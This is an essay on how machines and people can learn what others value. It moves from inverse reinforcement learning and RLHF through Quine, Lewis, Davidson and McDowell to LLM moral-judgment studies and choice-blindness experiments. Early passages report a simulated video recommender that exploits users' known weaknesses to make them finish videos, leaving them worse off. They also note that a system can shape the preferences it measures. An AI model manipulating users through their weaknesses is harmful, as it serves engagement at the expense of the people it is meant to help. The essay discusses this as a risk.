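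*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests that machines start from a more unified premise, resource rationality, which holds that people make sensible use of limited time and brainpower. Ruth might take cake out of habit because deciding on dessert every evening isn't worth the effort. Under this premise, it would be very improbable that she always does the opposite of what she wants, and choices she had thought about for longer would get more weight. The premise is good, but it is still a normative assumption, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues like it partly because it treats people as rational while forgiving their errors.

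A machine that has learned how people go wrong can also take advantage of it. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends videos to 150 users, each with five preferences and five weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. When the system knew both and tried to get users to finish the video, it succeeded about 77 per cent of the time, and users were worse off than if they had done something else. When it chose the video each user would like best, users finished only about 46 per cent of the time but were better off. These numbers depend on how the simulation values users' time, but the danger does not, because an accurate list of someone's weaknesses is useful to anyone who wants to exploit them.

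### Staying unsure

Stuart Russell, who helped invent inverse reinforcement learning, thinks designers shouldn't try to put the right values into a machine. Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI* that Russell wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer and to treat the predictions as "highly uncertain and incomplete". Russell avoids the word "values" because people think it refers to morality, whereas he means the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise".

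Uncertainty is a sensible protection against disaster. A robot that is unsure whether Ruth wants her old letters can ask before burning them, which a robot convinced of the wrong answer won't do. But uncertainty doesn't supply the missing premise. If the robot starts out thinking it a thousand times more likely that Ruth wants roughly what she pursues than that she wants the opposite, watching her will never change those odds, because both hypotheses predict the same behaviour. The robot therefore depends on its designers having chosen good odds at the start.

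The robot could also ask Ruth whether she prefers cake or fruit. Her answer is also behaviour, and if she reliably acted against her goals, she might answer against them too. But nearly everyone assumes that people usually tell the truth about such preferences, and that assumption is much easier to defend than a theory of her planner. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) combines watching with asking. The robot asks the person for further demonstrations that attend to particular features of the task, then treats her as more reliable about those features than about the rest. This method still assumes that people do better at what they have been asked to think about, but it lets Ruth take part in specifying her goals.

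### Which of these two answers is better?

The developers of language models have mostly relied on asking, though in a very restricted form. They take a prompt, have the model write two answers, and ask a person which is better. After collecting many such comparisons, they train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score R that fits the verdicts. The usual formula is the one for cake and fruit with β set to 1:

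P(A is better than B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, doesn't use a separate reward model but still learns from comparisons.

If 80 per cent of verdicts favour answer A, A should score about 1.39 more than B. As with Ruth, several situations could produce that number. Every rater may have wavered, or four in five may have been certain while the fifth found A offensive. The raters express a preference, if only by clicking, so this isn't purely outside specification. But it falls well short of articulation, because the developers ask raters which answer they prefer, not what they care about.

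In a review published in August 2026, Smart and colleagues examined how researchers in this area think about values. They started from four highly cited papers on training models with human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing and kept 94. Two of the authors read each paper and answered a list of questions about it, without automated tools.

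Of the papers reviewed, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. Eighty-two per cent used preferences as a proxy for values, compared with 9 per cent that based values on principles. Ninety per cent treated values as measurable, and 91 per cent did not specify whose values they referred to.

These figures are rougher than they look. The readers agreed only weakly on some questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was 0.47 on whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles, 0.22 on whether it defined them, and 0.13 on whether it treated them as fixed or changing. Kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same, and the readers gave the same answer about definitions for three papers in four. But Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at about 85 per cent, while their figures for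 individual questions average about 70.

Smart and colleagues' sample also favours their conclusion, because researchers who cite papers about training on preferences are likely to write about preferences. The 82 per cent therefore describes that branch of the field better than alignment research as a whole. The finding about definitions is more informative, since they had kept these papers for treating values as central.

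### What a ranking leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are not a good substitute for values, because people construct their preferences from values and reasons. In their account, a person first evaluates the options by several standards, then weighs the results against each other if she can, and then acts. Ruth may judge cake better for pleasure and fruit better for her health. Her ranking comes from weighing these judgments, so a machine that learns only the ranking can't predict what she will choose when someone offers her a sugar-free cake, or when her doctor gives her bad news.

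Sometimes she won't be able to rank the options, like someone who can't say whether losing the pyramids or the giant panda would be worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a reward function has to give each option a number, so it will record a ranking or a tie anyway. Reward functions also work poorly for commitments that stretch over time. A program that scores each of Anna's father's dinners by the current situation will miss his promise unless somebody included it in the description of that situation.

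They accept that learning rewards can work for some tasks. Someone buying groceries or planning a journey usually knows how to trade cost against quality or time against comfort, and a single score can represent the result well enough. The success of Google Maps is consistent with this. They object to using the same method for an assistant that helps someone with her whole life over many years.

For that purpose, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. This is plausible, since most people would rather have a good doctor than one who had merely studied their past choices. But the people affected would need a way to say what they care about, and the proposal includes no detailed procedure for that. Moral Graph Elicitation, in which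 a language model interviews people, is one attempt at such a procedure. A good assistant would also still need to know what a particular person wants, such as whether Ruth wanted cake.

The last difficulty Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise is that a machine can change the preferences it is trying to learn, a problem recommendation systems already face. As *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues, a measure of satisfied preferences therefore can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want. If the robot serves cake every evening until Ruth loses her taste for fruit, it will have a perfect record of giving her what she prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think designers would need to separate legitimate changes in a person's values from illegitimate ones, but admit that it isn't obvious how.

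## A stranger learning a community's moral words

The robot in Ruth's kitchen got its assumptions from its designers, but a person who moves to a foreign country has to bring her own. Imagine a linguist called Ilse who goes to live in a fishing village whose language no outsider has ever learned. She has no interpreter and wants to know what the villagers mean, believe and want. She can't work these out one at a time. When a man shouts something and throws a fish back into the sea, she can't guess what he said without some idea of what he wanted, and she can't guess what he wanted without some idea of what he thought was wrong with the fish.

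The philosopher W. V. Quine described a linguist in this position in *Word and Object* (1960). A rabbit runs past and a local man says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", then tests the guess by saying "gavagai" in other situations and watching whether people agree. But they would agree in exactly the same situations if the word meant "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would first have to translate "the same", and she could translate it to suit whichever guess she preferred.

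Quine concluded that two translation manuals could both fit everything the locals are disposed to say and still conflict, and that no further fact would make one of them right. He called this the indeterminacy of translation. According to *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the thesis implies that there is never one uniquely correct way to determine what people mean and believe.

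The uncertainty over how to translate "gavagai" matters little for values, because a man who wants gavagai for supper will be happy with the same stew under any of these translations. It would matter much more if two equally good translation manuals disagreed about whether he wanted his children to eat.

### All the facts about Karl

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis asked how far the physical facts about a man called Karl settle what he believes, desires and means. His imaginary interpreter knows all of those facts, including Karl's whole physical history, down to the motion of each particle in his body, and what he would do in other circumstances. Ilse will never know this much, but Lewis was asking what makes it true that Karl has one desire and not another, rather than proposing a way to do fieldwork.

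The physical facts can't do this without principles that connect them to beliefs and desires. Lewis takes his principles from common sense about people, and lists six:

1. Charity: Karl believes what he ought to believe and desires what he ought to desire, with allowances for his evidence and upbringing.
2. Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
3. Truthfulness: he and the people he talks to try to speak truly, and expect this of each other.
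4. Generativity: a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
5. Manifestation: what he believes normally shows in what he is disposed to say.
6. The triangle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether he expresses them in his language or we express them in ours.

Lewis thinks principles like these partly define the words "belief" and "desire". If no set of beliefs and desires came close to satisfying the principles, Karl wouldn't have any.

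The principles serve the same purpose as the normative assumptions that the robot needed, and Ruth's desserts show why one principle isn't enough. Rationalization excludes the theory that she wants the opposite of everything she does, because her desires would then be reasons against her actions. But the theory that she wants exactly what she does, including locking herself out, satisfies rationalization perfectly. Only charity excludes that theory, because locking oneself out isn't the kind of thing people ultimately want.

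Lewis expected the objection that what Karl ought to desire is only our opinion. He replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" He also refined the principle so that Karl needn't want the same things as his interpreter. It requires only that some common set of basic values would lead roughly to our desires given our beliefs, and to Karl's given his. Even this is approximate, because training can change basic values too, and Karl may have learned to like raw eel. Ilse may therefore conclude that the villagers don't share her fondness for privacy, but if she concludes that they share none of her basic values, she has probably made a mistake.

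Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. He thought it hopeless to deny that different analyses of a sentence's parts can fit the same meaning for the whole, as with Quine's rabbit. Some people, such as a compulsive thief with confused desires, also can't be interpreted in a way that satisfies every principle. But he refused to believe that two quite different accounts of Karl's desires could both fit perfectly. He said that anyone who proved the known principles allowed this would have proved that "we have not yet found all the constraints".

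He called this a credo, and it is hard to see what could count against it, but it is a reasonable policy. If the principles allowed one reading on which Karl loves his children and another on which he hates them, most people would look for a missing principle before concluding that he does neither.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later decided that he had been wrong to consider Karl in isolation, and compared him to a faulty pocket calculator. A certain electrical state means that a certain number is in memory because the state plays that role in other calculators of the same model, even if it does something else in the faulty one. Similarly, Karl might desire fame although nothing in his conduct suggests it, because he is in the state that normally makes human beings pursue fame. This would help an observer who knew a great deal about people in general. But Lewis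 admits that it may be unclear which group counts as Karl's kind, and if different groups give different answers, Karl's desires are to that extent indeterminate.

### Enough agreement to disagree

Lewis preferred a method in which the interpreter first works out Karl's beliefs and desires, treating his speech as just more behaviour, and then works out what his words mean. If this is possible, an observer could in principle specify someone's values before understanding a word he said. Donald Davidson thought that the interpreter had to work out beliefs, desires and meanings together. His 1984 lecture *Expressing Evaluations*, collected in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004), sets out how this might work.

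He begins with preferences, because they contain information about beliefs. His example is a choice between two mountains. The easier one may or may not give a view of the next valley, while the harder one certainly will. Suppose a climber gives the easy climb a value of 1 if he gets the view and 0 if he doesn't, and the hard climb a value of ½. If he thinks the easy mountain has a probability p of giving him the view, its expected value is

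p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

So if he chooses the easy mountain, he presumably thinks the view more likely than not. Anyone who knew enough about his preferences could work out his beliefs this way, but knowing his beliefs wouldn't reveal what he wanted.

Ilse doesn't yet know what the villagers' options mean to them. Davidson suggests that she could start by finding out which of two sentences a villager would prefer to be true, which she might discover without understanding either. With enough of these preferences, she could identify the expression that works like "not both" and use it to define "not", "and" and "or". She could then look for sentences that villagers become more confident of when it rains, and interpret one of them as "It is raining". If they also treat a sentence about pattering on the roof as evidence for it, that supports her guess. Davidson wants to show that such evidence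 could be enough to interpret a language, and what an interpreter has to assume to use it. He doesn't claim that anyone learns a language this way.

Ilse's main assumption is that the villagers are, by her own standards, mostly coherent and mostly right about the world. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, though the name is misleading because she has no choice about it. If she took the rain sentence to mean that the sun was shining, she would have to suppose the villagers were wrong about the weather every day, and then she would have no reason to think the sentence was about the weather.

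Davidson applies the same reasoning to values. Ilse identifies what the villagers want partly by what causes them to want it, which requires her to assume that similar things cause similar wants in her. Suppose she sees them pull a burned man out of a fire and give him water. She could interpret this as punishment by people who value pain and are ending his. But she would then have to reinterpret their word for "help", their faces, and what they do when they burn their own fingers, and she would have little reason left to attribute any values to them. Davidson concludes that common ground is "not subsequent to understanding, but a condition of it".

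Davidson uses the same idea to explain how anyone can compare the desires of two people. In *The Interpersonal Comparison of Values*, written in 1986, a woman selling a house judges that one of two buyers wants it more. The philosopher Frederic Schick had suggested putting people's preferences on a common scale by giving everyone's most preferred outcome one score and everyone's least preferred outcome another. Davidson objects that choosing this scale is a decision about fairness and doesn't show how much anyone wants the house. He thinks the seller already has a basis for comparison, because she could understand each buyer only by fitting his wants into her own scheme of values. According to Marcia Cavell's introduction to the collection, he holds that this would make the comparison merely subjective only if we had some other idea of what people's desires were really like. That answer seems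 too quick, since two careful sellers with different values might rank the buyers differently, and he gives no obvious way to choose between their rankings.

It is also unclear how much agreement the argument guarantees. In *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, Lillehammer accepts Davidson's account of interpretation for the sake of argument and finds that it supports agreement only on a limited range of basic values. Davidson himself described questions of fairness, justice and social welfare as remote from the values that make someone recognisable as an agent. Lillehammer also reports that Lewis, despite his own principle of charity, thought a view like Davidson's on mind and value "too good to be true". So Ilse can be fairly confident that the villagers would rather eat than starve and that they care about some other people, but she can't use charity to work out how they think a catch of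 fish should be shared.

If Davidson is right, an outsider can learn what people value without any of them explaining it to her. But an observer with no values of her own could not do this, however much she recorded, because she would have nothing to match against theirs.

### The skipper on the quay

By her second winter, Ilse spoke the language fairly well, but one word still gave her trouble. The villagers called some people *tesk*, clearly as a criticism. They said it of a man who sold his whole catch in town while his neighbour, whose boat was out of action, had to go round asking for food. They said it of a boy who made his friends beg before he would tell them where the mackerel were. Ilse wrote in her notebook that a tesk person keeps back what others need. But then they said it of a rich skipper who gave every household a crate of fish and stood on the quay to watch them collect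 it, and nobody said it of a widow who never gave anyone anything.

Ilse eventually understands that everyone who lives off the sea will need help sooner or later, and that the villagers think it shameful to make a neighbour feel small for needing it. After that she can recognise new cases. When a man lends his brother a net and asks after it every morning, she expects to hear the word, and she does.

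*Tesk* expresses what philosophers call a thick concept, one that describes and evaluates at once. English examples include *cruel*, *courageous* and *chaste*. Thin concepts such as *good* and *wrong* evaluate without describing much. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "thick concept" in 1985 for concepts that depend on how the world is and also give people reasons to act.

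In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), John McDowell used words like this against philosophers who hold that value judgements express attitudes and don't state facts. These philosophers, known as non-cognitivists, usually analyse a thick word as a neutral description with an attitude attached. The description decides what the word applies to, and the attitude adds approval or disapproval. McDowell's argument, applied to Ilse's village, goes like this:

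1. If *tesk* were a neutral description with disapproval attached, an outsider could learn the description without any grasp of why the villagers disapprove. She would then know which new cases they would call tesk.
2. No outsider could do this.
3. So *tesk* isn't a neutral description with disapproval attached.

McDowell accepted that if one act is tesk and another isn't, they must also differ in some other way, such as who was watching. But it doesn't follow that all tesk acts share something that could be stated without using "tesk" or a similar word. Ilse could describe a thousand of them in neutral terms, down to the weight of the fish, and still find no pattern to apply to the next case. The concept would then be "shapeless" at the neutral level, a term Simon Blackburn coined.

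The argument draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule, a connection Croom examines in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add 2 and does it correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and believes he is going on in the same way. The earlier examples don't force the next step on him. Most people continue the series alike because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing. McDowell thought that people who use a moral word together share this kind of sense, and that an outsider who has no feeling for it will go wrong as the pupil does.

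Blomberg reads McDowell as arguing that non-cognitivists need the two-part analysis because most of them want to treat moral discussion as rational. If a moral word expressed only disapproval, it would be hard to say what made one use of it correct and another a mistake.

### Which words come apart

The first premise applies only to some analyses of thick concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a thick concept might combine a description with a thin evaluation such as bad, where badness is a property that helps determine what the word covers. An outsider would fail to learn such a word only if she couldn't even imagine what people mean by calling things bad, which would be very strange and is certainly not true of Ilse.

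The second premise is plausible for *tesk* but not for every word that expresses an attitude. R. M. Hare, a non-cognitivist, gave the example of an insulting word for Germans. Anyone can learn whom the word applies to by learning who is German, without sharing or even understanding the contempt. Philippa Foot's example of rudeness is harder to classify. She thought that no one could consistently accept that something causes offence by indicating a lack of respect and deny that it is rude. Ilse might have as much trouble learning what counts as respect in the village as she had with *tesk*, so Foot's description may not be as neutral as it looks.

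Williams agreed with McDowell's argument, but he is also associated with the idea of an observer who understands a value without holding it. He said that an anthropologist must at least "grasp imaginatively" the point of a word like *chaste* to follow its use. Ilse might privately think that the skipper was generous and the village touchy. She could still correctly predict that people would call him tesk, as an atheist can learn what counts as blasphemy.

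McDowell accepted this, saying that an outsider who doesn't share a community's admiration need pose no difficulty as long as she tries to make sense of it. He and Williams disagreed about the insiders' knowledge. Williams allowed that villagers who call the skipper tesk may know something, but he thought they could lose this knowledge by reflecting on their way of life and giving up the word. He contrasted it with science, which he thought could aim at a description of the world that doesn't depend on any local point of view. McDowell doubted that the idea of such a description could support this contrast, and he didn't think that lacking one made ethics any less about the world.

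They agreed that Ilse needs to see what the villagers care about but doesn't need to care about it herself, and this matters more for the question of who can know what people value. But she still has less standing than a villager. She can report that the skipper is tesk by local standards, but if she thinks those standards are silly, she can't sincerely call him tesk, and she has no obvious claim to tell the villagers when they should stop using the word.

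Blackburn accepted that moral words might be shapeless but denied that this harmed non-cognitivism, because people's reactions can be shapeless too. The things that make people laugh probably have nothing in common except that people find them funny, and we don't conclude from this that jokes have a special property of funniness that amused people detect. If *tesk* expresses a reaction, Ilse will need some feeling for that reaction to predict it. She found that she did, so her experience in the village doesn't favour McDowell over Blackburn.

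Blackburn also separated understanding a moral word from applying it well. He wrote in 1984, in a passage Väyrynen quotes in *Shapelessness in Context*, that deciding which moral quality something has "means moralizing, and bad people moralize badly, but need not be confused". Two villagers could both know what *tesk* means and still have a moral disagreement about the skipper that a better definition wouldn't resolve.

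Väyrynen doubts that we can learn anything about values in particular from shapelessness. He found no direct argument in the literature that evaluative concepts are shapeless, and the strongest conclusion he had seen anyone explicitly defend was that, for all we know, they are. He also argues that many other words are in the same position. Pains, for example, may have nothing in common except being pains, since creatures with very different bodies might feel them. The word "toy" is another example, though nobody thinks toys raise deep questions about facts and values. A doll, a kite and a cardboard box have no shape or material in common, and an observer who didn't know what playing was would be very bad at predicting what children would call a toy next.

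This seems right, and it makes Ilse's difficulty look less mysterious. To apply many ordinary words to new cases, people need to know what interests those words serve. Moral words serve interests that may be unfamiliar to an outsider, so she has more to learn. But she learns in much the same way, and her initial unfamiliarity needn't stop her from knowing what the villagers value.

### A machine in the village

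McDowell's second premise is partly a prediction about what an outsider could do, and language models might seem to offer a test of it. They don't live in a community or depend on neighbours, so if they could predict people's moral judgements on new cases, perhaps nobody would need to grasp the point of a moral word to use it correctly.

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate 464 actions from earlier psychology studies, and its ratings closely matched people's, with a correlation of 0.95. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that such scenarios had appeared in the models' training data. They rewrote 30 of the scenarios to change the meaning but keep nearly the same words, sometimes altering a single letter. A man who cut off a village elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". They asked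 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the rewritten versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four models.

| | Correlation with people, original versions | Correlation with people, rewritten versions | Average change in rating after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
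| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | | | 2.20 |

Centaur is a version of Llama trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, but the extra training made almost no difference here. People rated a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.6 and one to release rightfully convicted prisoners at −1.35. GPT-4o-mini rated them at 3.86 and 3.81.

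The high correlations are less impressive than they look. People rated each of the 30 original actions as clearly good or clearly bad, with no average rating between −1.9 and 2.4. A rule that only sorted the actions into good and bad would have had a correlation of 0.99 with the published averages. The rewritten versions were a harder test, but they included odd scenarios that few people have considered opinions about, such as closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito. Participants disagreed more about most of these scenarios than about the originals. All four models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and a current one would probably recognise that the elder was being shaved.

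*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (September 2026) compared how people and language models judged an employee who kept quiet about wrongdoing or reported it inside the organisation, to an outside body, or to the public. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, both thought best of the character of the employee who reported it internally and worst of the one who kept quiet. Five models, each responding 200 times to every version, ranked the characters in the same order but attributed different motives to them than people did. A ranking of only four cases isn't hard to match, but the result fits the suspicion that a model can give the villagers' verdict on the skipper while misunderstanding what they hold against him.

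Models' explanations also give some reason to doubt that they understand moral words. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that models justified their answers to six different moral dilemmas in nearly identical ways, whereas people's reasoning varies with the case. Some models also gave lofty justifications that didn't match their choices. People do that too, so a poor explanation doesn't prove that a model lacks understanding.

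It also matters whose moral judgments a model predicts. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with international surveys. Some models correlated well with local moral opinion in many countries, while others had correlations near zero or negative. Ilse's villagers presumably answered no surveys, and a model that agreed with the average American about the skipper would misjudge him by the villagers' standards.

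Even a language model that predicted the villagers perfectly wouldn't refute McDowell, because its training text is full of people praising, blaming and explaining themselves. A system called Delphi was trained more directly, on moral judgements that its developers had collected from the public. McDowell's outsider has no access to the evaluative point of a word, but a model is trained on millions of attempts to express such points. If it succeeds, McDowell can say that it learned the point, or at least a usable substitute for it, from people's own articulations. His opponents can say that it found a neutral pattern after all, and the model's accuracy would be consistent with either explanation.

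A better test would train a model on neutral descriptions alone. It might get a few thousand accounts of who moved which fish where and who was standing nearby, each labelled by whether villagers called the act tesk, but nothing anyone said about shame or need. If the model then did well on unfamiliar kinds of case, like the borrowed net, there would be good reason to doubt the second premise. Such data would be very hard to produce, since even "lent" and "neighbour" imply obligations.

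### Asking for a definition

Ilse could have learned what *tesk* means a winter sooner by asking the villagers. An old woman might have told her that nobody should make a neighbour feel small for needing help. That articulates the value well, and it would have helped Ilse understand the skipper at once. But it leaves open what counts as making someone feel small, and what to do when the only way to help a proud man is to embarrass him.

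Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, makes this point about AI systems that developers train to follow written principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm. He draws on Buyl and colleagues, who examined data used for this training, in which labellers choose the better of two answers. In a large portion of the data, the principles conflicted or none clearly applied, so labellers had to use their own judgement. Labellers sometimes disagreed even when all the relevant principles favoured the same answer.

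The finished data show only which answer the labeller chose, so someone who inspects them later can't tell whether the labeller put helpfulness above safety, or thought that neither mattered and liked the shorter answer. Razeghi adds that testing a model on prepared pairs of answers may not reveal how it applies its principles when it writes its own answers, because it might ask a question or refuse, and the prepared answers may include neither. Ilse would have a similar problem if she tested her grasp of *tesk* only on a list of cases that someone else had chosen.

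His argument counts against the idea that people could hand over their values by writing them down, because readers would still have to interpret the text. Stated principles are still useful. The old woman's principle rules out a great deal, and judges apply vague laws every day and give reasons that others can review, which is roughly what Razeghi wants from AI developers.

The villagers have to interpret it too. One year the harbour committee pins up a list of the households that received free fuel, so everyone can check that the fuel was shared fairly. The old woman calls this tesk. Her sister, who has agreed with her about the word for sixty years, says it would be tesk to hand out fuel in secret, as if there were something to be ashamed of. Both know what the word means and accept the principle. Ilse might well have predicted what each would say, but that wouldn't tell her whether the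 list was tesk. There may have been no answer until the village argued about it.

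## A questionnaire with reversed answers: how well people know their own values

Ilse could have saved a winter by asking what *tesk* meant, but asking helps only if people know what they value. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested whether they do by using a clipboard and glue to reverse some of their answers to a questionnaire.

A hundred and sixty people walking through a park agreed to fill in a short survey. Eighty-one rated general moral principles, such as whether protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The other 79 rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. Each survey had 12 statements, which people answered on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree).

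Some of the statements on the first page were on a slip of paper that the researchers had lightly glued over reversed versions. When a participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there and came off the page. Suppose a participant called Maja had marked 8 for a statement that large-scale surveillance should be forbidden. When she turned back to the first page, her 8 now applied to a statement that it should be permitted. An experimenter asked her to read aloud and explain three of her answers, two of which had been reversed this way. To avoid misunderstandings, the experimenter also restated each opinion, beginning "So you do agree that..."

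Participants caught a little under half of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one. Those who caught a reversal usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and almost nobody suspected a trick.

Many people also argued well for the reversed answers. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. On at least one reversed statement, 53 per cent of participants argued for the opposite of what they had marked, clearly enough that all three raters agreed which side they were on.

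People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching reversals. People were better at catching them when they had given the statement an extreme rating, but they still missed 31 per cent of reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. These reversals may have been easier to spot only because the change was larger. Reversing a 9 turns it into a 1, while reversing a 6 only turns it into a 4.

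Hall and colleagues consider the possibility that people never really had an attitude if they don't notice when it is gone. They are reluctant to accept this because it would mean that half the Swedish population had no articulated attitudes on the most visible moral issues of the day.

A less drastic explanation is that Maja values both privacy and safety, and so has reasons for either answer. She only had to say which should take priority, so the reversal may have changed her ranking without changing either value. This is less convincing for someone who first says it is deplorable to hide immigrants facing deportation and later says it is commendable, though even that person may both respect the law and pity the immigrants.

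### A week later

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, that tested whether the new opinions would last. Participants used a tablet instead of a clipboard to mark how far they agreed with 12 political statements, and the tablet then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only had to confirm their answers, and the rest also had to explain them. People accepted about half of the altered answers, although they could change any answer with a button on the screen.

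They then rated the same statements on paper, once within minutes and again about a week later, before anyone told them about the trick. The table shows the share of answers that had moved to the opposite side from the original answer.

| | Altered answers that people accepted | Altered answers that people corrected | Answers the tablet left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, minutes later | 73% | 10% | 11% |
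| First experiment, a week later | 41% | 10% | 12% |
| Second experiment, minutes later | 67% | 6% | 13% |
| Second experiment, a week later | 47% | 8% | 17% |

The first column probably exaggerates the effect of the trick. People were more likely to accept an alteration if they had been unsure of their answer or close to the middle of the scale, and such answers move to the other side more easily anyway. Comparing all the altered answers with all the untouched ones is fairer, since the tablet chose at random which to alter. On a scale of 100 points, the alteration moved answers by about 12 or 13 points within minutes. A week later the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. That effect is modest, but it is surprising that a false report of someone's own opinion had any effect after a week.

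Strandberg and colleagues also found that among people who accepted an alteration, those who had explained "their" answer moved about 10 points further than those who had only confirmed it. They conclude that giving reasons strengthens the new attitude. If they are right, this is an example of Taylor's view that articulating a value changes it, though here people were explaining an answer they hadn't given. But people who had to explain their answers also corrected slightly more of them, so those who still accepted an alteration may have been less attached to their original view. Across all altered answers, explaining added only about 3 points, which could easily have been chance.

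The effect doesn't last in every domain. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found a change in people's preferences between faces, but Strandberg and colleagues report that it had disappeared after a week. McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, used the method to alter religious beliefs and attitudes in three studies.

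### Noticing without saying so

Researchers call the failure to notice such a switch "choice blindness". *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) gives good reason to doubt that people who say nothing are blind to the switch. In its first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two photographs. On 8 of 30 trials, a computer then showed them the one they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They objected to 56 per cent of the switches, but when they later saw all the pairs on a sheet, they picked out 84 per cent. Whether or not they had objected, their pupils had also widened when a switched picture appeared, as pupils do when people are surprised.

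Ten people never objected. Nine of them said they had thought the switches were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen.

A second experiment used black-and-white photographs of women's faces. Its 23 participants later identified only 29 per cent of the switches they hadn't mentioned. Across both experiments, the researchers estimate that people had noticed about two-thirds of the switches they didn't mention.

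Social pressure seems to be part of the reason people don't point out the reversed answers. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that participants reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. People surveyed in a park may well assume that the experimenter has the right questionnaire.

It is hard to say how far this applies to moral opinions. Hall and colleagues also questioned people afterwards, finally showing them the slip and asking whether they had suspected anything like it. Very few said they had noticed a reversal without correcting it. Some may have been embarrassed to admit it after defending the opposite view. But the possibility that people noticed and kept quiet doesn't easily explain the opinions that were still different a week later, because someone who knew the tablet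 was wrong could have marked her real opinion on the paper form.

People also notice altered answers more often when the subject matters to them. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites a study in which people caught nearly all the changes to answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. It also cites *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* as evidence that people catch more changes on issues they feel strongly about.

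### Invented reasons

Psychologists say that people confabulate when they sincerely give an explanation that has no basis in what happened. Maja confabulates if she explains an answer she never gave. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people also confabulate about choices they did make. In their best-known example, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. Nobody gave the pair's position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

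Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain why they did something, they apply a theory about what would plausibly make someone do it, rather than observing the process that led them to do it. These theories are often correct, so the explanations can be right, but Nisbett and Wilson thought that even the right ones don't come from direct awareness.

A 1970 experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell resembles the tablet study. Participants wrote essays against their own opinion, and those who felt free to refuse usually moved towards the view they had defended. When Bem and McConnell asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, unaware that they had changed their minds.

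Critics have questioned how much this research can prove. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that participants may have responded to what the experiments seemed to demand of them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper can't observe the effect of a stocking's position, but she may still know that she compared the stockings and cared about how they felt.

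This distinction matters for values. Suppose the woman at the hospice applied partly because the advertisement happened to be at eye level. She would be wrong to say that its position didn't influence her, but she could still be right that she thinks nobody should die alone.

Giving reasons can also make a choice worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who did only this had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler argue that people who give reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words, such as how lumpy the jam is, and then adjust their liking to fit.

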